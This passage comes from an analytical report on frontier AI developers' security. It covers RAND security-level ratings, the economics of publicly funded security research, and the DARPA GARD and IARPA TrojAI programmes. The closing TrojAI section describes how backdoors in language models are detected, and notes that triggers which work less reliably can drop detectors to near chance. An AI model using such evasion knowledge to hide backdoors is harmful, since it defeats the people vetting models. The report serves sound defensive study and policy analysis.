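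RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (July 2026) extends the approach to know-how. It lists 44 attack routes and defines its own five security levels, because limits on outgoing data do little to protect an idea. RAND says that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures at the lower levels, but this is a guess rather than an assessment of the companies.

### The ratings of December 2026

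On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or slightly below level 3, citing security assessments and two people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah. If the rating is right, the companies can probably keep out most criminals but not a determined state. A company slightly below level 3 may also be vulnerable to its own staff, depending on which security measures it lacks.

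Some coverage went further than the rating. The summary of *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts both companies below the "required" level 3, although RAND's levels are voluntary. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) describes the scale as covering tampering and exploitation as well as theft, but RAND's report covers only the theft, copying or mimicry of weights.

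Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, told the paper that the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the companies' spending on security did not match what they say about the risks, and that the government should require them to do more.

Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems, according to Faisal. Protothema reports that the company also said that defending against advanced states needed more investment and that protecting the most powerful models required co-operation between government and industry. OpenAI said that model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. In the reported responses, neither company claimed to have reached a higher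 level.

Anthropic's objection matters because an assessor without access has to work from public documents, interviews and inference. Such an assessor could rate a company too low by missing a strong control it has not disclosed, or too high by missing a badly configured server.

### What the companies have committed to

Anthropic's own statements are better evidence, since the company has little reason to exaggerate its weaknesses. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it adopted stricter security aimed mainly at criminals and ordinary insiders. In an August 2026 risk report, it said its security for models at least as capable as Opus 4 was not good enough, according to Faisal. It described sophisticated insiders, and states using new chains of zero-days, as "out of scope" for its current safeguards. It added that no other frontier developer's security was good enough either.

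That statement fits a rating of about level 3. RAND gave OC4 and OC5 a better than 80% chance of finding and using a zero-day against an ordinary technology company, and Anthropic does not say it could stop a state that used several together. Opus 4 is a year and a half old, and Anthropic has since released much more capable models.

Safety policies of this kind usually base security requirements on what a model can do. RAND noted in 2024 that OpenAI and Anthropic had both published such policies but had not yet included concrete plans for security measures. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has since used RAND's levels to recommend how well the company should protect models with particular dangerous abilities. Committing to reach a level once a model becomes dangerous enough helps only if the company can reach it in time, and many SL4 measures involve hardware and buildings, which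 take longer to change than software.

At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive set out further voluntary measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that the company now trains sensitive models on isolated computing clusters to make their weights harder to steal, and is gradually replacing outside software components with its own. It has also dealt with more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities, though this number is hard to interpret without knowing how many remain or how serious they were. Isolated clusters resemble one of the SL4 measures, but one measure alone does not raise a system's security level.

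Security work also takes time and staff away from AI development. Anthropic delayed pre-training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, and moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safeguards, monitoring and related work. Amodei said no safety incident had caused the delay. Protothema points out that tighter access controls and restrictions on research data could slow companies that are competing with one another, which may explain some of the gap Neuberger described.

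### Earlier outside assessments

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an analysis from spring 2026, reached a similar conclusion before the Financial Times did, rating the security of frontier companies as broadly equivalent to SL3. This rating is compatible with Rosen's harsher statement, because a company with most but not all SL3 measures is broadly at that level without fully meeting it.

The same analysis describes a reported breach at Anthropic in April 2026, in which an unauthorised group used an outside contractor's access to reach the Mythos Preview model on the day of its limited release. Reaching a model is much less serious than copying its weights, but the case shows why RAND lists vendors as a separate route and why SL3 requires suppliers to match the company's own security.

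Gladstone AI's 2025 report, which warned of cheap sabotage, was bleaker and did not use RAND's scale. It found that attackers could also steal models from the leading AI data centres, according to TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*. It also described sites still under construction, including those of OpenAI's Stargate project, as probably vulnerable. Edouard Harris, who co-wrote the report, warned that companies might end up with dozens of sites that they could not retrofit to the necessary standard. If he is right, hiring more security staff later would not raise a company from SL3 to SL4.

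### The *AI Security Priorities* study

*AI Security Priorities*, published in July 2026, reports which projects experts thought would do most to improve AI security. It does not rate any company. Gekker and colleagues say they drew on more than 20 leaders. Five of the 30 people invited to scoping interviews took part, and they helped produce a first list of 60 projects. Fourteen people attended a workshop, where they added ideas and rated each project's importance from 1 to 5. Another seven estimated how much effort each project would take. Two researchers then searched public sources for existing work on each project. The final list had 68 projects.

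Gekker and colleagues did not average the importance ratings directly. They converted 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, to match the wording of the scoring guide, and then took the mean. They calculated cost-effectiveness as

cost-effectiveness = average importance / (average effort × (existing projects + 1))

The "+1" stands for the new project, which would share the credit equally with those already under way. The last column below is the divisor that the published scores imply.

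| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness | Implied divisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| National strategy to deter theft and sabotage | 46.89 | 0.18 | About 260 |
| Confidential computing | 42.73 | 0.02 | About 2,000 |
| Public-private investment in secure AI | 38.50 | 0.17 | About 230 |
| Methods for assessing companies' security | 36.83 | 1.74 | About 21 |
| Specifications for top-tier red-teaming | 18.00 | 1.27 | About 14 |
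| Shared hub of security resources | 8.75 | 2.29 | About 4 |

A deterrence strategy ranked first on importance, and the resource hub ranked first on cost-effectiveness. Deterrence could mean, for example, that the US government commits in advance to sanctions against any state that steals a model's weights. That requires agreement across a government, whereas a few people could put security guides and training material in a public online repository. The hub's importance score was less than a fifth of the deterrence strategy's, but it was divided by a number almost 70 times smaller to calculate cost-effectiveness.

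One weakness of the formula is that it counts every existing project equally, regardless of size or success. Confidential computing scores lower because several large companies already work on it, even though researchers keep breaking their products. The formula also misses secret work, so it may overstate how neglected some areas are.

The published top ten for cost-effectiveness also omits methods for assessing companies' security, which had the second-highest score. Gekker and colleagues list these methods only among the most important projects, although a risk framework for AI agents appears in both rankings.

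### How much one rating can change

The ranking depends heavily on how many people gave a 5, because the ratings were converted to a scale that runs up to 100. Since each rating was a whole number and there were no more than 14 raters, an average of 46.89 for deterrence is possible only if nine people rated it and gave it four 5s, two 4s, two 3s and a 2. If one of those 5s had been a 4, deterrence would have scored 36.89 and come seventh.

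Confidential computing also received four 5s, seven 4s and nothing lower. Its average rating was higher than deterrence's (4.4 versus 4.0), but it ranked lower because more people rated it, so the four 5s made up a smaller share of its ratings.

The hub's first-place ranking is even less robust. Only one combination of ratings matches its average and spread: one 5, one 4, five 3s, four 2s and a 1. The rater who gave the 5 therefore supplied 100 of the 105 points behind its importance score. If that rater had given it a 4, its cost-effectiveness would have fallen from 2.29 to about 0.33, and it would have dropped out of the top ten.

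Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that the conversion may amplify extreme ratings and that small groups make the results sensitive to individual raters. They also publish the spreads that make this check possible. It would be reasonable to use the study as a list of projects that informed people take seriously, but a funder should not treat the ranking as a measurement.

### Commercial interests and familiar names

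Gil Gekker, Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo, who co-wrote the study, work for Irregular, a company that sells red-teaming, security assessments and audits to AI developers and governments. Lahav and Omer Nevo founded the company and hold shares in it. The study discloses that several of its recommendations could expand the market for Irregular's services, and that Irregular's researchers helped design the interviews and the workshop. Another co-author, Everett Smith, co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for monitoring AI agents, and the study recommends more oversight of agents.

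RAND gave its peer reviewers the full disclosure and asked them to check whether the method favoured the authors' businesses. The workshop participants, who set the importance scores, are mostly anonymous, so readers cannot check whether any were customers. The results do not seem to promote the authors' businesses, since the top two places went to a government strategy and to information sharing, and Irregular's most obvious product, security assessment, is missing from the published cost-effectiveness list. But Irregular and RAND researchers drew up the first list of projects, and raters could score only the projects presented to them.

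The same people appear in several of these assessments. Irregular notes that Lahav, its chief executive, co-wrote the 2024 RAND report. Sella Nevo, a senior author of the 2026 study who has also proposed a sprint toward SL5, was another co-author of that report. Three more of the 2026 authors (Vijay Bolina, Lisa Einstein and Nicole Nichols) are among the experts RAND thanked in 2024, as is Neuberger, who criticised the companies in the Financial Times. Some overlap is unavoidable in a field as small as AI security, but it makes agreement between these sources weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources would be.

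### Judgements that nobody has scored

RAND's estimates for state attackers depend on knowledge that readers cannot check. Many of its national security interviewees said that the vast majority of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public. If so, a count of public cases would understate the danger, which is a good reason to ask insiders. The experts also disagreed most about state attackers.

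One of RAND's rules may also have pushed the scores upward. The researchers discarded an expert's opinion if evidence directly contradicted it, for instance when someone called an attack infeasible although criminals had already carried it out. A lack of known cases, however, would not contradict a claim that an attack was easy.

Nobody has checked the accuracy of these experts' estimates against real outcomes, and the lack of confirmed weight thefts leaves little to check them against. Later research offers a rough check on a few estimates. In 2024, RAND estimated that even a crime syndicate had at most a 20% chance of getting through physical hardware security. The cheap DDRop device has since defeated some of the protections in confidential computing. An outsider would still have to get into the building to install it, but the estimate now looks too low for an insider who works in a data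 centre.

RAND's own SL3 measures call for a better check, in which a well-funded, elite outside team with access to the design and code tries to reach the weights and tests what an insider could do. Amodei and Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, have both argued for giving independent evaluators access to companies' internal systems. If such teams published even their overall success rate, outsiders could compare it with the ratings.

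## The argument for paying for AI security research with public money

If the ratings are right, the leading AI companies can keep out most criminals but not a determined state. Several American think tanks argue that the federal government should pay for part of the research needed to improve security. They rely on four claims. When somebody steals or corrupts a model, the company that built it bears only part of the loss. A company that spends heavily on security while its rivals don't will fall behind. The armed forces need kinds of protection that few other customers would pay for. And governments know things about foreign intelligence services that companies can't find out for themselves.

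The think tanks set out much of this case in reply to two federal consultations in 2025. In February the Trump administration asked the public what to put in an AI Action Plan, a general policy for the industry. IAPS and the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that works on innovation policy, replied in March. In April the administration asked which AI research the government should fund over the next three to five years, and said it would also consider the replies to its first request. IAPS replied again, as did the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defence think tank.

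Officials had already accepted the general principle. The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information* (2025) said that a new research plan would pay particular attention to work that industry is unlikely to do because it may bring no quick return, and listed security and reliability among the possible examples. The think tanks therefore mainly had to show that AI security is that kind of research. This is less obvious than it is for, say, pure mathematics, because AI companies lose money to theft and so have a reason to fund security themselves.

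Some replies proposed other priorities. ITIF, a think tank that promotes technological innovation, proposed "unlocking AI" as the guiding goal of federal AI research in its *Comments to OSTP and NITRD* (2025). Research toward that goal would compete with security research for the same money.

### Companies bear only part of the loss

An externality is a cost that falls on people other than the decision-maker. Nevo gives the clearest example for AI in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay published by IFP. If a foreign state plants a backdoor in an American model and saves it for a war, the company's profits don't suffer in peacetime, so it has little commercial reason to look for the backdoor. IFP reached the same conclusion in its own reply, calling the industry's low spending on security a "clear market failure". These sources are not independent of one another, since Nevo co-wrote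 the 2024 RAND report that IFP and IAPS both cite.

Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb, two professors at the University of Maryland, published a model in 2002 that makes the claim exact. Suppose a company has a probability v of suffering a breach if it spends nothing extra on security, and would lose L in the breach. Spending z lowers the probability to v/(az + 1), where a measures how much protection each dollar buys. The company's total expected cost is

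cost = vL / (az + 1) + z

The first term is the expected loss. It falls as the company spends more, but each extra dollar lowers it by less than the one before. The company should stop when another dollar lowers the expected loss by exactly one dollar, which happens when avL / (az + 1)² = 1. Solving for z gives

z = (√(avL) − 1) / a

If v = 0.2, a = 0.01 per million dollars and a breach would cost the company $5 billion, then avL is 10. The company's best choice is to spend about $216 million, which lowers the chance of a breach from 20% to 6.3%. If the same breach would cost society $50 billion, including the company's $5 billion, then avL is 100. The best spending for society is $900 million, which lowers the chance of a breach to 2%.

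These inputs are illustrative, because nobody has measured what a frontier developer would lose if a state copied its weights, let alone what everyone else would lose. Gordon and Loeb's formula also treats a breach as a matter of chance, whereas a spy who finds one route blocked will look for another. But the conclusion that the company will spend too little on security does not depend on the particular numbers. It holds as long as society stands to lose more than the company and extra spending still buys some protection.

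People in corporate security often quote a rule from the same model. *Investing in Cybersecurity* explains that, for two broad classes of breach formula, a company should never spend more than about 37% of its expected loss on security. Researchers have since found formulas for which the rule fails. The company in the example follows the rule, spending 22% of the $1 billion it expects to lose without extra security. It still spends less than a quarter of what would be best for society, because the original rule counts only the company's own loss. Gordon and Loeb later extended their model to cover losses outside the company.

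In the model, a small firm with the same v and a would spend nothing extra if it stood to lose less than $500 million. Some of the AI industry's suppliers are in roughly that position, and attackers have already used suppliers to reach bigger targets.

### But the companies are rich

One objection is that these companies can pay for their own security. American firms invested an estimated $109.1 billion in AI in 2024, according to CNAS's *Securing America's AI Future* (2025), while federal spending on AI research has levelled off at around $3.3 billion a year, according to the Atlantic Council's *AI innovation*. Anthropic's computing bill for the first half of 2026 was 13 times the $684 million shortfall in the example.

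IFP anticipated this objection and argued that the total matters less than what the money is spent on. Companies have greatly improved what models can do without equivalent progress on robustness or security. Public money has changed the direction of research before, as with the early internet, satellites and the Human Genome Project.

That answer works for research that no company would do, but it is weaker for security measures that companies understand and could buy. In the example, raising spending from $216 million to $900 million would cost the company another $684 million and cut its own expected loss by another $216 million, so it has good reason not to do it even though it could afford to. If companies can pay but won't, a government could require them to pay instead of using public money.

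### Research, rules, liability and contracts

Gordon and Loeb's model shows a gap between what companies spend on security and what would be best for everyone. It does not show that research is the best way to close that gap. A regulator could require the higher spending, a court could make companies pay for the harm that follows a theft, or a government could buy only from companies that meet a standard, as Congress has told the Department of Defense to do.

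Research raises *a* in the formula, so each dollar spent on security buys more protection. Suppose a research programme doubled *a* to 0.02. The last column of the table shows society's expected loss plus the company's spending on security, excluding the cost of the research.

| Policy | Company spends | Chance of a breach | Expected cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $216 million | 6.3% | $3.4 billion |
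| Research doubles a | $174 million | 4.5% | $2.4 billion |
| Rule requires the best spending | $900 million | 2.0% | $1.9 billion |
| Research and a rule together | $657 million | 1.4% | $1.4 billion |

With research alone, the company keeps part of the benefit, because protection has become cheaper and it spends $42 million less than before. The rule does better in this example, but research would do better if it improved *a* by more. Every company can also use the results of research, an advantage the table leaves out, while each company has to pay the cost of a rule separately.

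Liability could in principle do as well as a rule. If the company had to pay for the whole $50 billion, it would choose to spend $900 million. If courts made it pay a quarter of the outside loss, it would spend about $470 million. *Cybersecurity Investment Guidance* (Farrow and Szanton, 2016) uses legal cases to estimate how much of such outside loss the courts already make firms bear. But theft by a foreign intelligence service is close to the worst case for liability, because the victims would have to learn of the theft and then connect it to the harm they suffered, perhaps years later and in another country.

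Contracts reach only companies that want something from the government, but most large AI developers want electricity and building permits as well as sales. IFP proposed "Special Compute Zones" where the government would speed up permits and help finance power plants for AI sites of at least five gigawatts. In return, the companies would commit to security strong enough to withstand attacks by a state. This would cost taxpayers less than buying that security for the companies.

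The best argument for funding research is that some of the necessary protection cannot yet be bought. A regulator can require every developer to keep weights off laptops, because companies know how to do that. But it cannot usefully require servers that protect their memory from someone with physical access, because a $159 device has defeated the leading products. IFP wrote in 2025 that no AI training data centre had reached SL4. Nevo wrote that no existing site or plan could make full use of frontier AI and also protect it from the most capable states. Rules therefore look like the better way to get companies from SL2 to SL3, where most of the measures are familiar, but going above SL4 requires technology that has not been invented yet.

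### Does the secret keep its value?

Because stolen weights become outdated within months, a critic could say that they don't justify a long research programme. Suppose the theft in the example came so late in the model's life that both losses were half as large. The company would spend $124 million, and society would want it to spend $607 million. The gap would narrow from $684 million to $483 million, which weakens the case for acting but does not remove it.

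A stronger objection is that research starting now will not protect any model that companies are selling today. Nevo replies that the work has to begin before models become dangerous enough to need it, because otherwise the government would be years away from being able to protect them. That is a sound reason if models keep improving, as they have so far. The objection also applies only to copied weights, because stolen know-how helps a thief with the next model too, and a backdoor may be most valuable long after somebody plants it.

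Open-weight models raise a different doubt, because if anyone can download a model that is only a few months behind the best, a thief gains only a few months' lead. The Atlantic Council reports that on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, Chinese open models grew from 1.2% of use at the end of 2024 to 30% over the course of 2025. IFP partly accepts the point and wants the government to support open models in general, while keeping secure only those with abilities that favour an attacker, such as advanced skill in hacking or biology. But a few months' lead in finding software flaws can matter a great deal, because defenders need that time to repair them.

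Open models also strengthen the argument for public research on detecting backdoors. IFP wrote in 2025 that nobody had a reliable way to find one in an open model. A hospital or power company that downloads an open model cannot ask its developer to run the tests, particularly if the developer is Chinese. A company that found a good method would struggle to charge the millions of people who benefit. The US government has not said much about how it would handle this problem. Stan (2026) points out in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* that the White House's August 2026 strategy for national security technology does not mention open weights.

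### Spending alone in a race

Nevo and IFP both argue that competition puts a careful company at a disadvantage. If one developer diverts staff and computing power to security and the others don't, the others release better models sooner. Anthropic's delay to its next flagship model, while it worked on safeguards, gives some idea of how large the setback can be. It also shows that a company will sometimes accept such a setback voluntarily.

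Nevo cited developers' published safety policies as evidence that they were not planning to protect themselves properly. In 2025 Google DeepMind planned only SL2 protection for models that could substantially help cause mass casualties. OpenAI's policy named no concrete security measures, even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. A company may do more than its policy promises, but in August 2026 Anthropic admitted that no frontier developer's security was good enough, which suggests that Nevo was broadly right.

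Nevo adds that AI will help attackers before it helps defenders. An attacker can try a new tool against old weaknesses the day he gets it, while a defender has to test it, get approval and install it on systems already in use.

This premise is a weak argument for research because it describes a coordination problem. Every company might prefer that all of them spent more on security, and a requirement that applied to all of them would bring that about. Research makes security cheaper, but a company that skips the cheaper version still saves money and time. IFP seems to recognize this, since it proposes the bargain over permits and power as the remedy for the race and puts its research proposals in a separate part of the reply.

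Companies can also coordinate without a law, up to a point. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Annual Report 2025* describes the SL5 Task Force that the institute set up, where decision-makers from major AI companies work with data-centre operators, chip firms and national security officials on a roadmap to SL5. The agenda for a July 2026 workshop at NIST lists the task force's draft SL5 requirements for AI data centres alongside a RAND standard for SL3. A common standard makes it easier for companies to raise their security together and for customers to see which companies haven't.

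### Military needs and commercial ones

CNAS wants the federal government to fund research that there is no commercial incentive to do or publish. It puts robustness and reliability for national security first among the areas it recommends, because officers will hesitate to rely on a system whose reasoning they cannot examine. IFP makes a similar argument about systems that behave unexpectedly in new environments, where armies often use them.

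The premise fits some threats much better than others. Only a few armed forces would buy a detector that can recognise a truck under a printed pattern, seen from a drone through haze, and much of the data useful for building one is secret. By contrast, every company that sells AI agents needs to stop prompt injection, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already pay for a great deal of work on it.

Public money could replace private money. If the government pays for research that OpenAI would have done anyway, OpenAI saves the cost and the public gets nothing extra. In *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023) reported on a workshop of researchers, lawyers and officials. They thought that industry might underinvest in security, so they advised governments to complement the research that companies already have reason to do, not repeat it. Similarly,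 the White House's August 2026 strategy tells agencies to "complement rather than compete with private sector investment" and to do more where companies have less incentive, according to MeriTalk's *White House Strategy Sets National Security Tech Priorities for Federal R&D*.

The principle is hard to apply because a company asking for a grant has every reason to say that it would not do the work otherwise. One test is to ask the company to pay part of the cost. IFP suggests a prize, partly funded by industry, for chip and server casings that resist tampering. The administration has gone further and now requires recipients of research grants to share costs with other funders, according to the Atlantic Council's *How will Trump's new science strategy change US research?* (2026). A cost-sharing rule may exclude projects that companies would fund in full. But it favours projects with a commercial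 backer, and the 2025 consultation was about research that does not have one.

A sceptic could also fairly ask why the next ten years of grants should do better than the research so far. Scientists have been publishing attacks on image classifiers, and defences against them, for more than a decade, yet Nasr and colleagues found that variants of known attacks still regularly break the defences. Musser and colleagues were unsure how far any general defence against several kinds of attack was possible.

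Academic research on AI security was limited and badly aimed. Musser and colleagues wrote that, by some counts, research on attacking and defending AI made up less than 1% of academic work on AI. Much of it assumed an attacker who could change individual pixels, which hardly any real attacker can do. Resistance to prompt injection has improved a lot since 2025, but companies achieved that by training their own models on huge numbers of attacks, so the improvement is weak evidence for funding research with public grants.

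Much of AI security does not depend on making models impossible to fool. Engineers can limit how fast data leaves a building, isolate an agent from files it doesn't need, or prove mathematically that software does what its designers intended, though these measures have limits too. Musser and colleagues thought that many obstacles were social. Developers are rewarded for small gains in performance, and security comes second. One person at the workshop said that adding a model to a product took two lines of code, while adding defences could take hundreds. Musser and colleagues suggested paying for free software tools that would make defences nearly as easy to add, and for test sites where companies could check their models. Both are cheaper than searching for a general defence and more likely to produce something useful.

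### What governments know about attackers

IAPS argues that state hackers may be growing too capable for even the richest companies to handle alone. Its *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025) says that protecting AI from these hackers takes legal powers, intelligence and an ability to coordinate across industries that only governments have. It asks for research toward SL4 and SL5, classified briefings for AI developers, and an expansion of the TrojAI programme on backdoors. CNAS similarly thinks federal researchers can bring neutrality and access to classified material to AI testing.

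This claim is probably the hardest of the four to dispute. If most advanced state attacks stay secret, as many of RAND's interviewees said, companies are trying to defend against attack methods they don't know about.

Still, this is mostly an argument for sharing information with companies. A briefing costs little and takes an afternoon, once the people in the room have security clearances. Research becomes relevant when the government knows of an attack method that nobody can yet stop, or already has a defence it has not shared. Nevo raises the second possibility, saying that the government has developed ways to protect equipment from tampering that it has been reluctant to share. He wants agencies to license or release them so that chip makers can build them in. That could be the cheapest improvement available, because taxpayers have already paid for the research. However, the NSA also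 collects intelligence by breaking into foreign systems, which gives it a reason not to reveal every weakness it knows about.

The president took up much of this in June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Department of Defense, the Department of Energy, the intelligence agencies and the NSA 120 days to form partnerships with AI companies. The partnerships may cover threat intelligence, joint attack exercises, help with vetting staff, and security research "that the private sector cannot undertake alone", a phrase that sums up the think tanks' argument. The memorandum came with no money. Participation is also voluntary, so the companies that most need help could stay out.

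### Secrecy and foreign-born researchers

Working more closely with intelligence agencies brings more secrecy. Scientists find each other's mistakes by publishing, and AI security has depended on this more than most fields because published attacks exposed the weak defences. If the best results become classified, university researchers will keep testing ideas that people in government already know don't work. CNAS's criteria favour openness, since they include research that companies have no incentive to publish. A government could pay for open research on general methods and classify only findings that reveal a specific weakness in a specific system, but officials who must decide quickly tend to classify too much.

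Vetting is a more serious concern because the AI workforce is so international. Nevo wants government agencies to develop screening for AI staff with access to sensitive systems, and says this may need exceptions to employment law. He cites the rules for nuclear plants as a precedent, but the nuclear workforce is much less international. According to IFP, most US-based AI researchers with doctorates were born abroad, and immigrants founded 66% of the top AI start-ups. IFP wants to bring in more of them, and in the same document calls for personnel screening at advanced data centres.

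The fear that screening will turn into suspicion of Chinese scientists has a basis in the Justice Department's China Initiative, which began in 2018 as a campaign against economic espionage and went on to prosecute several academics over undisclosed ties to China. Prosecutors dropped the case against Gang Chen, an MIT engineer, a year after arresting him. The department ended the initiative in 2022 and acknowledged that it had created a perception of bias. In June 2026 the export order on Anthropic's models covered the company's own foreign employees, regardless of their record.

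MeriTalk reports that the August 2026 strategy also calls for automated vetting of research proposals and continuous monitoring of funded projects. The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) says that protection must respect "Americans' rights and liberties" and not unduly slow innovation, but that wording offers little reassurance to Chinese doctoral students in California.

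Linwei Ding's case, which supporters of screening are most likely to cite, is weaker evidence for screening than it seems. He had worked at Google for about three years before his first known uploads, so a background check at hiring would probably have found nothing. The monitoring of what he copied failed. Limits on copying and rules requiring two people to approve sensitive actions apply equally to everybody, and they also catch the American employee who steals because he needs money. Much of the access-control research Nevo proposes would reduce the need to judge people by where they were born.

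### The SL5 sprint

Nevo's essay has the most detailed plan for spending the money. He wants the White House to coordinate a two-to-three-year effort in five areas.

| Area | Main proposals | Suggested agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Audit AI companies' code, replace insecure parts automatically, make mathematical proof of software practical for non-specialists | NSA, CISA, DARPA |
| Hardware | Release government anti-tamper technology, develop chips and clusters that resist physical attack, map the supply chain | National Science Foundation, DARPA, Commerce |
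| Staff | Screening, tighter access controls, protection for people whom foreign agents threaten | CISA, with the defence agency that handles security clearances |
| Buildings | Feasibility study, small pilot sites, then full-scale secure data centres | Departments of Defense and Energy |
| Shared operations | Attack exercises every quarter, intelligence on threats to AI | NSA, Cyber Command, CIA |

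Only the first two rows are mainly research. In the exercises, government teams would attack important AI systems using undisclosed software flaws, physical break-ins and borrowed staff credentials, methods that commercial testers mostly cannot use. The exercises would produce the evidence that security ratings currently lack. They would also give spy agencies regular access to private companies' most valuable property, and Nevo does not say what would stop the agencies from keeping what they found.

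The buildings would cost by far the most. Nevo estimates that full-scale construction would cost tens of billions of dollars, for sites that the government would own and run with private partners, as it does the national laboratories. Even $20 billion would equal about six years of federal spending on AI research. IFP itself proposed only a single pilot cluster at SL4, which the Department of Defense would build and operate.

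Nevo defends the cost as "optionality". The government would develop the tools now and use them only if AI became important enough to need them, so companies would not have to slow down in the meantime. This answers the complaint that security holds back progress, but the option is worth much less if nobody can use it quickly. Companies may be unable to retrofit the sites they are building now, as Gladstone AI warned, and a new chip design helps only after factories have made the chips and developers have bought them.

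The pilot sites would only partly solve the problem. They would run finished models but not train them, so that the government could move a model there if it turned out to be dangerous. But the move would not affect a state that had already copied the weights during training. Some important decisions, such as how to lay out a building, therefore have to come before anyone knows whether SL5 is necessary, and the option costs more than the research alone.

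### What became of the plan

The office that ran the 2025 consultation received 332 usable replies and posted them that June, according to NITRD's *Comments received in Response To Request for Information* (2025). The earlier consultation on the AI Action Plan had drawn 10,068. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), published in July, called for a new National AI Research and Development Strategic Plan. The American Institute of Physics reported that the strategic plan's priorities were to include fundamental advances in interpretability, control and robustness.

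A year later the research plan had not appeared. In late June 2026, NITRD's list of publications still gave the Biden administration's 2023 update as the latest version. In August, Stan wrote that the White House science office still owed an AI plan, but did not make clear whether she meant this one. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) found that by 27 August the administration had completed 7 of the Action Plan's 103 recommendations and partly carried out 54. It could not verify 33 of the recommendations from public records, and some of that work may be secret.

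The ideas have survived in other documents. A September 2025 memo put AI at the top of the government's research priorities for fiscal 2027, according to Axios' *AI and quantum lead White House research priorities* (2025). The August 2026 strategy lists AI security among its priority technologies, with more detailed plans promised for each field. The June memorandum ordered a roadmap for high-security computing sites, "subject to the availability of appropriations".

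Nevo wants the National Science Foundation to help fund the hardware research. The administration's 2027 request would cut the foundation's budget by more than half, according to the Atlantic Council, though Congress sets the final amount.

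## What government research programmes fund and what they have produced

The US government has funded research on protecting AI from attack since 2019, and two of its larger programmes have finished. In December 2018 the National Academies, which advise the government on science, held a workshop for the intelligence agencies on making machine learning robust to attack. Within a few months DARPA and IARPA, the defence and intelligence research agencies, had each announced a programme. Officials were then worried mostly about AI that classified images, but by the time both programmes ended they were worried mostly about AI that wrote text and code.

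### GARD

DARPA's GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception) worked mainly on evasion, such as stickers that make a car's software misread a stop sign. Earlier defences protected only against specific attacks their designers had defined in advance, according to DARPA (2019). In a programme description quoted in Route Fifty's *DARPA outlines adversarial AI defense* (2019), the agency wrote that the field was "increasingly pessimistic" and suspected that defences might be much harder to build than new attacks.

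Intel and Georgia Tech led one of the GARD teams in a four-year effort that Intel described only as "multimillion-dollar". The Department of Defense requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025 because the work was ending, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024).

GARD's most visible products are free software tools. One is Armory, a testbed where researchers can run a defence against known attacks under repeatable conditions (DARPA, 2021). Armory uses the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a library of attacks and defences that predates GARD and that the programme paid to improve. Some of the new defences came from work with Google researchers. DARPA gave some of the tools to the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which can adapt them for military use.

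Matt Turek, a deputy director at DARPA, called GARD's defences "state-of-the-art" in March 2024, but a defence can be better than the alternatives and still be weak. DARPA does not seem to have published a figure for how much harder GARD made it to fool any military system.

The Armory testbed addresses a real problem. In its budget documents, the department partly blamed "weak methods for testing and evaluation" for the brittleness of earlier defences, and researchers who test their own defences can easily choose weak attacks. But Armory supplies known attacks, and the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke with tailored attacks had also done well against known ones.

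### TrojAI

IARPA's TrojAI programme looked for backdoors in AI models. According to its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), work began in 2020, and an extension in 2022 added work on removing backdoors once they were found. The programme assumed that an agency had acquired a finished model from somebody else and could not see the training data. A detector received the model and had to judge whether it contained a backdoor.

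NIST and other testers trained collections of clean and poisoned models and kept some of them hidden. Research teams submitted their detectors as sealed software packages, which the testers ran on the hidden models. NIST posted the scores on a public leaderboard that outsiders could also enter. The testing rounds began with image classifiers in June 2020, moved on to language tasks, object detectors, game-playing agents and software that spots malicious PDF files, and reached large language models in 2024.

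The teams settled on two approaches. One is weight analysis, in which a detector looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. This is fast, and it worked best on small models when the team had many similar models for comparison. In a large model, the backdoor changes too small a part of the statistics to stand out.

Trigger inversion works backwards from the bad behaviour to the trigger. For an image classifier, the detector searches for the smallest patch that would make the classifier give each possible answer for almost any picture. If one answer needs a much smaller patch than the others, that patch is probably close to a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call this arguably the most successful approach, especially as models grew, but it takes far more computing.

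Searching for triggers is much harder in text than in images. A computer can change a pixel slightly and check whether the score changes, but no word lies halfway between "cat" and "bridge". One team got around this by representing each word as a blend of many words during the search. Trying every possible trigger is impractical because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 33 trillion three-token triggers, which would take about a thousand years to test at a thousand per second.

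In the language model round of April 2024, the top detectors from four teams scored a perfect 1.0 on ROC-AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random poisoned model as more suspicious than a random clean one. Random guessing would score 0.5 on average. All the poisoned models in that round had triggers that worked more than 95% of the time.

The testers then ran the same four detectors on 12 models whose triggers worked less reliably, and in the worst case the score fell to roughly the level of guessing. This was a small test, and in an earlier round on question answering, a similar change lowered the typical detector's score by less than 0.05. Still, an attacker would accept a less reliable trigger that is harder to find, particularly if he can try it many times.

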